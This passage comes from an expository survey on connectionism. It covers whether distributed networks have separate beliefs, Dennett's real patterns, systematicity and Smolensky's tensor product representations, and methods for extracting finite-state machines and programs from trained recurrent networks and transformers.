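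"Add *-ed*" is therefore a fair summary of many of the network's outputs, but it is false as a description of how the network produces them. Of the kinds of system Derthick and Plaut distinguish, the network best fits those that do not follow rules.

### Can beliefs be separate causes?

People also explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology requires more of a system than behaviour that fits its predictions. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. This requires each belief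 to be a separate state that can affect his reasoning while others do not.

To show that a network may have no such states, they trained one, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and 5 biases. Training stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although it had not been trained on either.

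Every answer depends on many of the 73 numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur contributed to a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it held the extra fact.

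They argue that if the best models of human memory are distributed networks of this kind, and are meant as models of thinking rather than of the hardware beneath it, then beliefs do not exist. They take no position on whether such models are the best.

One reply is that a belief might be the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a pattern of activity disappears when the next input arrives. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they see no way to say that one disposition affected an answer and another did not. They concede that finding a hidden, separate encoding of each sentence would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics need to show that such an encoding is likely.

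In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) dispute the assumption that whenever the units and connections encoding one item are active, every other item they encode is active too. They present a network as a counterexample and conclude that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary.

The two-unit linear network from Smolensky's analysis shows how such a counterexample can work. Changing both its weights, 0.5 and 0.25, to 0.375 removes the effect of the pattern (1, −1) and leaves the effect of (1, 1) unchanged.

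- The state (3, 1) contains both patterns. It leads to (1.75, 1.25) before the deletion and (1.5, 1.5) after it.
- The state (2, 2) contains only (1, 1). It leads to (1.5, 1.5) both before and after.

The information stored about (1, −1) therefore affects one answer and not the other, although the network uses all four weights to compute both. The deletion also changed every weight, so widespread differences like those between Networks A and B do not rule out separate encodings. But this example is much easier to analyze than Network A because the network is linear and we know the patterns in advance.

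Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the features with separate causal roles in their model were not truly distributed. The dispute therefore depends on what "distributed" means. If it means that each item is spread over many shared weights, items can still have separate effects. If it means that no method of analysis can separate the items, then they lack separate causal roles by definition, and the open question is whether any given network is distributed in that sense.

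Other critics reject the demand for separate causes. Bogdan (2015) describes folk psychology as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, and denies that it assumes any particular design of the mind. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a theory can fail to support folk psychology without refuting it, just as quantum physics does not imply that there are no tables or chairs. These replies would also make it easier to attribute beliefs to language models, since an attribution could be correct even if the model had no separate state for each belief.

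### Real patterns

Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed as alternating black and white bars with some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, so the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it takes fewer. This test does not depend on finding a separate part for each belief.

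If nine dots are wrong, we can describe the picture by naming the bars and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits to locate, so the list takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 exceptions would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the picture itself. But a more efficient code can record them in about 730 bits, so there is still a pattern. At 50% errors, the bars can no longer be detected, and no code saves any bits on average.

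An observer can also leave the errors out and report only "bars, with 25% noise". Dennett thinks people use beliefs to predict behaviour in the same way. They accept some wrong predictions because working out what every neuron will do is far too much work.

He illustrates the saving with the Game of Life, a grid of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Someone could in principle arrange about 10¹³ cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised it could often predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction might fail if the program played badly or stray cells damaged the machine. The chess computer is a designed symbol processor, so it does not answer Rosenberg. But Life also contains "gliders",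 five-cell shapes that travel across the grid and are not written into the rule for single cells.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett replies that orderly patterns need not come from an orderly source. In his example, he began with dots scattered loosely around five centres, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although nothing in the process specified where their edges should be.

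Dennett also holds that a pattern that supports prediction has causal power. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. His notion of a cause is therefore broader than that of Ramsey and colleagues, who require a belief to be a distinct state inside the system.

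### How many errors, for how much saving?

Dennett sets no maximum error rate, and no single maximum would work. Suppose several observers of the noisy three-unit network, in which each unit flips with probability 0.1, try to predict whether the first unit will be on at the next step.

| What the observer knows | Bits needed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Whether the first unit is on | 1 | 17% |
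| The majority | 1 | 10% |
| All three units | 3 | 10% |

An error rate has to be compared both with guessing and with the best prediction from the units. The majority's 10% error rate does not count against it, because knowing the entire microstate gives no better prediction. The first unit also shows a real pattern by this standard, since it achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement on guessing. But the majority is the better choice because it makes fewer errors using the same resources.

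Choosing between two descriptions is harder when the more accurate one also costs more to use. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose Jones is wrong 10% of the time and Brown's extra calculations cost 2 dollars per prediction. Brown's accuracy saves 1 dollar per prediction if an error costs 20 dollars, and 5 dollars if an error costs 100 dollars, so Jones does better in the first case and Brown in the second. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, even where they lead to different predictions, and that the choice between them is practical.

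Dennett makes the same point against Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. A description of the neurons will always predict more of the details, but people will not stop talking about beliefs if the neural description takes too long to use. Stich could accept all of this and still say that beliefs are only useful fictions. Dennett thinks that once we know how accurate each description is and how much work it takes to use, there is no further question about whether beliefs are real.

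The error rate also depends on the inputs. For the thermostat unit with the slightly wrong weight, the rule fails in 2% of cases if room temperatures are spread evenly between 10 and 30 degrees. If they stay between 19.5 and 20.5, as they might in a well-heated room, it fails in 40%. Anyone who claims that a rule is 98% accurate should therefore say for which inputs.

The saving is also easy to overstate, because a fair comparison has to include the length of the alignment map. In the room network, naming one of the five room types takes fewer than 2.4 bits, while listing the units takes 40. But the name is useful only to someone who knows which units belong to each type. Dennett raises this problem for a scheme that gives each picture a name. Naming every possible picture of 900 dots would require names as long as the pictures themselves.

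*Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) addresses the related problem of deciding which of the many patterns in data correspond to something in the world. For a network, shortness alone does not decide this, because a description can be short and exact and still predict almost nothing, like the parity of the ring of cells.

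## Can an activation vector have the parts of a symbolic expression?

Labels such as "kitchen" or "majority on" describe the whole state of a network, but a sentence has parts in particular positions. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks have no states with parts of this kind, and that any theory of the mind needs such states.

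### The argument from systematicity

A capacity is systematic if the ability to do some things is intrinsically connected to the ability to do certain others. People who understand "cats chase dogs" also understand "dogs chase cats". A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may know only one of these sentences, but native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn believe thought in general is systematic, in animals as well as people.

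This argument doesn't assume that a mind can in principle have an unlimited number of thoughts. Another of their arguments does, and connectionists tended to reject that idealisation because everyone's actual performance is finite.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by constituents, and illustrate this by comparing two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first follows a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" literally contains "A", so the same rule works for every conjunction, including new ones. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The node itself has no parts, only its label does, and changing the labels would not change what the network does. Training could strengthen this connection without creating one from "C and D" to "C".

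Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading each node over many units doesn't help. A pattern of activity over many units has parts, but those parts need not stand for A or for B.

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network's states have no constituents, its design doesn't explain why related abilities occur together. If they do have constituents, and the network's processes respond to them, then Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network merely implements a symbol system, as the transistors in a computer do. They didn't object to such a network, but they denied that it would be a new theory of thought.

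Some critics denied that thought is systematic, but McLaughlin later defended that premise in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky accepted that a network needs structured states and worked out how activation vectors could serve as such states.

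### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string AB, the roles are "first position" and "second position", and the fillers are the letters A and B. A designer gives each filler and each role its own vector, for example

$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (0, 1), \quad r_1 = (1, 0), \quad r_2 = (1, 1)$$

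To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is called the outer product, or tensor product, and has the symbol ⊗. We can arrange the four products in a square, with a row for each filler number and a column for each role number:

$$A \otimes r_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \otimes r_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

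The tensor product representation (TPR) of the whole string is the sum of these bindings. The same procedure for BA binds B to the first role and A to the second:

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the letter vectors alone would give (1, 1) for both AB and BA, but the tensor products differ. In a network, AB is a pattern over four units with activations 1, 0, 1 and 1. A unit need not be reserved for one letter in one position. The third unit, for example, is active in AB because B is second, and in BA because B is first.

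Multiplying each row of the square by (1, −1) and adding up the results gives the letter in the first position. For AB, the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is A. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives (0, 1), which is B, the letter in the second position.

This works because (1, −1) gives 1 when multiplied by *r*₁ in the same way, and 0 when multiplied by *r*₂, so it keeps the filler of the first role and cancels any filler of the second. Smolensky calls (1, −1) and (0, 1) unbinding vectors. He proves that if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then every role in a structure has an unbinding vector, so every filler can be recovered exactly.

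A simpler method is to multiply by the role vector itself. This works, apart from a change of scale, if the role vectors are at right angles. In the example they are not, so multiplying AB by *r*₁ gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of the right letter and the wrong one.

### The choice of roles

Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier networks with structured inputs or outputs used special cases of his method. The circuit model had a separate pool of units for each quantity, which amounts to giving each role a vector with only one active unit. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network used neighbouring sounds as roles. It represented "weed" as a *w* between the start of the word and *ee*, an *ee* between *w* and *d*, and a *d* between *ee* and the end.

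Neighbour roles suit the past tense because the correct ending depends on the sound before it, but different strings can have the same bindings. In both *aaa* and *aaaa*, there is an *a* after the start, an *a* between two others and an *a* before the end. Position roles distinguish these strings, but they fail when a network adds the vectors for two pairs to hold both at once, because the sum for *ab* and *cd* is the same as for *ad* and *cb*.

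Whether a vector preserves a structure therefore depends partly on how the designer divided the structure into roles, before any multiplication takes place.

### When roles outnumber dimensions

Role vectors with two numbers allow at most two linearly independent roles. Suppose we add a third position with the vector *r*₃ = (0, 1), which equals *r*₂ − *r*₁. The strings ABA and BAB then have the same representation:

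$$ABA = BAB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No method of reading this square can determine which string it came from.

In larger spaces the loss is more gradual. Smolensky analysed role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in a space of *N* dimensions. If a network uses the simpler method of recovery, each additional binding interferes with the answer by an average of about

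$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

relative to the correct filler. This is 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.008 for 10,000. The total interference is as large as the correct filler at about 13 bindings for 100 dimensions and 126 for 10,000. These are conservative estimates because they add up the sizes of the errors, while in practice positive and negative errors partly cancel.

A tensor product can always take another binding, but each addition makes all the bindings slightly harder to read. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, in contrast to a conventional memory with ten registers, which stores ten items perfectly and has no room for an eleventh. A fixed network can therefore represent structures of any size, but it can represent them exactly only up to some limit.

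### Symbolic functions in one step

Fodor and Pylyshyn also required processes that respond to structure. For example, a network should be able to swap the two letters of any string, and not just of the strings it has met. With the vectors above, it can do so by multiplying the square by a fixed matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

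The matrix turns AB into BA by exchanging *r*₁ and *r*₂. It leaves the fillers unchanged, so it works for any two fillers, including vectors no one has used before. A network with these weights that succeeds for a clock above a stove must also succeed for a toaster above a bathtub.

Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, extends this to binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch. Let *L* and *R* be the role vectors for the two branches. The tree [dogs [chase cats]] then has the vector

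$$\text{dogs} \otimes L + (\text{chase} \otimes L + \text{cats} \otimes R) \otimes R$$

The word "cats" has the role *R* ⊗ *R* because it is on the right branch of the right branch. Taking out a tree's left or right branch is a basic linear operation, and so is making a tree the left or right branch of a new one. Chains and sums of linear operations are also linear, so a network can carry out many of these steps at once with one set of weights.

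In Smolensky's example, a network converts the passive sentence "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" into the form admire(George Bush, few world leaders). A symbolic program following his definition would extract a branch seven times and build a new tree twice. The network multiplies once and has no intermediate states that correspond to those nine steps.

For vectors that encode trees, this meets the condition for an exact symbolic description, since both routes lead to the same output tree. But Smolensky stresses that no algorithm over symbols describes how the network gets from input to output. The network computes the symbolic function only by multiplying and adding activations.

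The result covers functions that combine the four tree operations with replacing or deleting individual symbols. Such functions rearrange a fixed number of branches near the top of the tree and carry along everything below, so "few world leaders" could be any phrase, however long. The weights therefore consist of one finite block that repeats for deeper positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn also complained that enlarging a network's memory changes its computation, whereas a longer tape doesn't change a tape machine's program. The repeating block partly answers this complaint, because a deeper tree needs only more copies of the same block.

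However, the copies require many units. If *L* and *R* have two numbers each and a filler has 50, trees with up to five levels of branching need 3,150 units, and trees with up to 20 levels need about 105 million. Trees of unlimited depth need infinitely many.

Many simple functions are also outside the class because these operations process each binding separately. For example, a linear unit can't give 1 whenever the two letters of a string match and 0 whenever they don't. The vectors for AA and BB add up to the same total as those for AB and BA, so the unit's responses to the two pairs must also have the same total. But the correct responses add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. For the same reason, a linear network can't check whether a sentence is passive before applying the rule for passives.

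### Grammar as a search for harmony

Smolensky returned to the idea of harmony to describe grammars. A grammar might contain the rule that a symbol X can have the branches Y and Z. He gives every symbol in a tree a penalty of 3 points, and every legal link between a symbol and one of its branches a reward of 2, which the two symbols share equally. A symbol in the middle of a tree has one link above it and two below, so it scores 0 if all three are legal. Each illegal link lowers the tree's total by 2. With some adjustments for the top and bottom of the tree, grammatical trees score 0 and all others score less.

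The score depends only on pairs of constituents, so a network can store it in the weights between the units of a TPR. Smolensky proves that such a harmony function exists for every language that a system of rewrite rules can generate. Grammatical structures are then the maxima of harmony, but a network isn't guaranteed to reach them.

The network can get stuck on a lower peak, but random changes and a slowly falling temperature can prevent this, as in the circuit model. The highest point in the landscape is also usually a compromise between several trees that satisfy different constraints, so it isn't the vector of any tree. Smolensky therefore adds a second process, with an attractor at every vector that encodes a structure, and gradually increases its influence.

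In simulations of simple language tasks, the combined network reliably reached the best structure when the process ran slowly enough. When the process ran too fast, the network still settled on a symbolic structure, but sometimes the wrong one. Smolensky had no proof that the method works in general.

### Are the constituents causes?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published in 1990) objected that tensor products don't have constituents in the relevant sense. They held that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is, just as "A" is present whenever someone writes "A and B" on a tape. When the four units have the activations 1, 0, 1 and 1 for AB, the pattern for A in the first position, which is 1, 0, 0, 0, is not present. They argued that a pattern that isn't present can't cause anything,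 so it can't explain why the network's abilities are systematic.

The example seems to strengthen the objection further, because the four activations alone don't determine which analysis is correct. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same numbers would represent a mixture of A and B in the first position and B in the second.

Smolensky's answer, as the 2012 paper states it, accepts part of the objection. He agrees that the network manipulates individual activations, which have no meaning on their own, and not the meaningful constituents. But he still needs the constituents to specify which function the network computes and to explain why its weights compute it. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, also uses this separation of levels to argue that a network can be systematic without implementing a classical system.

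Fodor (1997) was not persuaded by Smolensky's account. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, he read Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees. This raises the question of what the vectors add to the explanation if the trees account for everything systematic about the network's behaviour. One answer is that the vectors explain how the network can compute the function without going through the steps of a symbolic program, and why it makes errors when it runs out of space or time.

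Whether the constituents can be causes depends on what counts as a cause. A researcher can change the first letter of AB without changing the second by adding (−1, 0, 1, 0) to the four activations, which gives (0, 0, 2, 1), the vector for BB. If the rest of the network reads the first position with (1, −1), it now gets B instead of A, and it still gets B from the second position. The first letter therefore has its own effect on later processing, although no units are dedicated to it. The later connections also determine which analysis is correct, because they extract the fillers of *r*₁ and *r*₂ rather than those of another pair of roles.

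Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the units' activities caused anything. But by the same reasoning, only the voltages in a computer cause anything, not its symbols. The difference is that a computer usually stores each symbol in a separate place, but constituents can have separate effects without being stored separately, as the two patterns in the linear network did.

In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) argue that a brain that bound parts together by multiplying could not achieve the compositionality of human thought. One drawback of the method is that if the vectors for A and B are at right angles, so are the vectors for A in the first position and B in the first position. Measured by angle, the two have nothing in common, although they share a role. This is a reason to doubt tensor products as a model of human thought, but it doesn't affect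 the proof that a network can recover the parts.

### Possible and necessary systematicity

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that it isn't enough to show that a network can be systematic, because the theory has to explain why minds of this type must be. Hadley, who disputes their argument, describes it as resting on a general principle of nomological necessity, or necessity according to natural laws.

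TPRs do not guarantee this. A linear network that turns one four-unit string into another has 16 weights. In the network that swaps letters, the matrix's four numbers determine all 16, because the same matrix applies to every filler. A designer could instead choose weights that swap A and B correctly but produce nonsense for a third letter, C.

A tape machine doesn't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could give it a rule that applies to "A and B" and to no other conjunction. A system of either kind is systematic only if it has suitable rules or weights as well as structured states. This makes the complaint a weaker reason to prefer classical symbols, but it doesn't explain how a network would get suitable weights.

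Linear networks provide some systematicity without special design. The vectors for AB and BA have the same sum as those for AA and BB, so a linear network that has learned to swap AB, AA and BB correctly must also swap BA correctly. But if a new symbol C uses a unit that was never active during training, the training examples don't determine the weights from that unit.

The debate did not produce an agreed winner. According to the 1994 paper *On being systematically connectionist*, no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples, including Smolensky's.

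An activation vector can have the parts of a symbolic expression, in the sense that fixed operations can recover, replace and rearrange them exactly. In every example above, however, a person chose the roles, the vectors and the weights. Ordinary training only reduces a network's errors, and many other codes might reduce them equally well. McCoy (2025) proposes that trained networks come to use tensor products implicitly, and tests this by fitting TPRs to their activation vectors.

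## Can a finite-state machine be read out of a trained network?

A finite-state machine, such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked, is the simplest symbolic description to look for in a trained network because its states have no parts. Researchers have recovered exact machines from many small recurrent networks. Results on transformers are mixed and depend heavily on the training data.

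### When two histories lead to the same state

A finite-state machine has a finite list of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Some states are accepting. The machine accepts a string of symbols if it ends in an accepting state and otherwise rejects the string.

Suppose a machine has to accept every string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain three 0s in a row. It only needs to track how many 0s the string currently ends with.

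| State | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with no 0 (start) | one 0 | no 0 | yes |
| Ends with one 0 | two 0s | no 0 | yes |
| Ends with two 0s | failed | no 0 | yes |
| Failed | failed | failed | no |

The strings 1 and 001 correctly lead to the same state, because any continuation has the same result after both. The strings 1 and 10 need different states, because adding 00 to 1 gives 100, which is acceptable, but adding it to 10 gives 1000, which isn't. Adding only one symbol would not reveal this difference, since 10, 11, 100 and 101 are all acceptable.

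Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation has the same result after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that this rule gives the smallest machine for the task, with one state for each group of equivalent histories. If there are infinitely many groups, as there are when checking whether brackets balance, no finite-state machine can do the task. Five open brackets need five closing ones and six need six, so every number of open brackets needs its own state, and a finite machine can check nesting only up to some fixed depth.

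These groups form a closed coarse-graining, because two histories that agree under every continuation still agree after the same next symbol. The rule can also be used to test whether many network states count as one symbolic state. A researcher can give the network two histories that should share a state, add the same continuation to both, and compare the outputs. A single difference shows that the histories aren't equivalent for the network. Agreement is weaker evidence, since no one can try every continuation.

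### Clustering the hidden states

The first researchers to look for such machines examined activations. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained a recurrent network to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar. The trained network could recognise the grammar perfectly. They had also grouped the hidden activation vectors by similarity. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), they report that the vectors encoded information about the entire path through the grammar, so one state of the grammar could correspond to many vectors.

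Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further and extracted grammars from networks both during and after training, without using prior knowledge of the grammar. A common procedure for such extraction has four steps:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which cuts the space of activation vectors into boxes.
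2. Start from the network's initial vector, feed in each possible symbol, and record which box the new vector falls into.
3. Repeat this from every new box, using the first vector that landed there to represent the whole box, until no new boxes appear.
4. Treat the boxes as states, and merge any that no continuation can distinguish.

The third step assumes that the grouping is closed, meaning that all the vectors in a box lead to the same next box. The number of boxes also grows very quickly with the number of units. Two intervals for each of 50 units give 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about a million billion. Researchers can instead collect the vectors that actually occur and sort them into clusters, but they usually have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

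Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that networks trained to behave like finite-state machines can get worse on long strings because their internal states are unstable. A machine that matches a network's behaviour on short strings may therefore fail to match it on longer ones.

### Kolen's objection

The machine that this procedure extracts can depend on how finely the researcher divides the space. Consider a network with one hidden unit, whose activation *x* starts at 0. At each step the network adds the input *u*, which is 0 or 1, and halves the result:

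$$x' = \frac{x + u}{2}$$

The activation always stays between 0 and 1. Dividing this range into halves gives a two-state machine that remembers the last symbol, because *x* is in the upper half exactly when the last input was 1. Dividing it into thirds gives a three-state counter. Each 1 moves the counter up a level and each 0 moves it down a level, unless it is already at the top or bottom. Both machines are exact, and dividing the range into any other number of equal parts also gives an exact machine.

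Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, made this kind of argument against the early extraction methods. He imagined a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who regularly writes down whether the dot is on the right or the left. The record is a run of *r*'s followed by a run of *l*'s, and the two lengths differ by at most one. Wheels that turn at different speeds produce runs of different lengths, so a machine that describes all of them has to count without limit. A finite-state machine can't do this, but a machine with a simple stack memory can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the record has three matching runs, and a stack is no longer enough. Since the wheels are the same in both cases, Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines which kind of machine a physical system seems to be.

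His other argument concerns systems that magnify small differences. One of his examples doubles *x* at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. If we divide the range into halves, values below 0.25 stay in the lower half, while values from 0.25 to 0.5 move to the upper half. The lower half therefore has two possible successors, and the extracted machine looks random although the system is deterministic. Smaller intervals don't solve the problem, because each step doubles an interval's length, and the longest interval, once doubled, can't fit inside any single interval.

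Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started the network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points were producing both possible outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's entire attractor.

These arguments are strong against any method that fixes its regions in advance, but weaker against the merging rule, which refers only to outputs. Suppose the output in the one-unit example reports whether the last input was 1. The middle third then contains both 0.4, where the answer is no, and 0.6, where it is yes, so the counter can't predict the output. The two-state machine can, and dividing the range into quarters only adds states that the merging rule removes. Kolen himself defines a state by the merging rule. He also accepts that extraction can be useful to an engineer who wants the machine and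 will discard the network.

### Learning the machine from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built a method around the merging rule. They used L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on all strings. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

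Because no one can try every string, Weiss and colleagues answer the second query by comparing the proposed machine with a rougher one, which they build by dividing the network's activation space into regions. At first the whole space is a single region. When the program finds a string that the two machines classify differently, it runs the network on that string. If the proposed machine is wrong, L\* uses the string to correct it. If the rougher machine is wrong, the program splits one of its regions. A specific string therefore justifies each split and each state in the final machine, which largely answers Kolen's complaint about arbitrary divisions.

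The method recovered the correct machine for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages and, with a limit of 30 seconds, recovered a machine for exactly the target language in 36 cases. On some of the same networks, dividing each unit's range in two often gave more than 60,000 states and hadn't produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds.

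Some of the most useful results came from networks that had learned the wrong thing. One network classified simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. After about three minutes, the method's proposed machine had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what this network had learned. A finite-state machine that correctly described the task would have agreed with the network on all 42,000 examples without describing the network accurately.

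The method doesn't guarantee a correct answer even when it finishes. The two machines can agree and both be wrong about the network. In one experiment, the program accepted a two-state machine that turned out to be a poor match for the network.

### Networks that match a coarser machine

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) started from the correct machine and looked for its states in the network. They trained recurrent networks on about 500 randomly generated languages, whose smallest machines had up to 14 states. For each network, they then fitted a function that predicts the machine's state from the network's activation vectors.

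The predictions were often not very accurate, and more complicated functions did no better than linear ones. But accuracy rose when the researchers merged a few of the machine's states. Merging always makes prediction easier, since there are fewer states to choose between, so they also tried merging states at random. The mergers they chose improved accuracy considerably more than the random ones.

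The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, two of the machine's states each read a run of letters from *a* to *d*, but at different places in the address. The vectors for these two states were hard to separate, perhaps because the network handled the letters the same way wherever they occurred.

Any two states of the smallest machine differ under some continuation, because the merging rule would otherwise have combined them. A network that actually treats two such states as one must therefore make a mistake on some string. Michalenko and colleagues describe the coarser machine as accepting every string in the target language and some extra ones. Their networks only had to reach a certain accuracy, so they may make such mistakes. A network may also keep the two states apart in a way that the fitted functions failed to detect. Comparing its outputs after continuations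 under which the states differ would distinguish these cases.

### From a network to a program

A finite-state machine can be very large even if the rule behind it is simple. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the rule as a short computer program. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. It then sorts the hidden activation vectors into clusters and tries to label each cluster with a list of bits or whole numbers. This turns the network's behaviour into a table of labels, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

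The vectors of the network trained to add two binary numbers formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted program uses the method children learn at school. It adds the two digits and the carry, writes down one digit, and carries the other. Each state in this description has parts, since each bit has its own meaning and rule. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, but the evidence that the network does the same still comes from test data.

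MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the count measures success at extraction rather than learning. They found two main reasons for failure:

- Noise and nonlinearity sometimes blurred the clusters, which put a few wrong numbers in the table, and no short formula fitted it. One example was the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers.
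- Some networks stored information in continuous quantities, which have no clusters to label. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list.

A network may have a symbolic description even if an extraction method fails to find one. MIPS succeeded on a network trained to keep a running total modulo 3 but failed on one trained to do the same modulo 4, although a four-state machine can do the modulo 4 task and the network answered every test correctly.

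The form of the program also depended on the simplification step. One network summed the last five numbers. Without simplification, its program had five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and mixed with one another at each step. With simplification, each variable stored one of the last five numbers. The two programs compute the same thing, for the same reason that any choice of patterns in Smolensky's linear networks obeys exact laws. Michaud and colleagues preferred the second program because it is shorter and easier to read.

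### Taxi routes and Othello

A transformer does not carry a single hidden state from one symbol to the next, but the merging rule still applies because it depends only on histories and outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to test whether transformers had learned the street map of Manhattan.

They trained transformers on millions of routes between places where real taxi rides began and ended. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. The correct state is the current intersection together with the destination, and 4,580 intersections give about 21 million such pairs.

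The models seemed to have learned the map. Their next turn was almost always legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. A linear function fitted to the activations could usually identify the current intersection.

Legal next turns are weak evidence that a network tracks state, however. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Two positions may allow the same short sequences of moves and differ only in which very long ones are legal, so the researchers tested longer sequences.

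The first test used two routes that arrive at the same intersection and have the same destination. It sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%. A single disagreement counted as a failure to merge. The second test used two different states and found the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. It then measured how many of these the model also accepted from the first state and rejected from the second.

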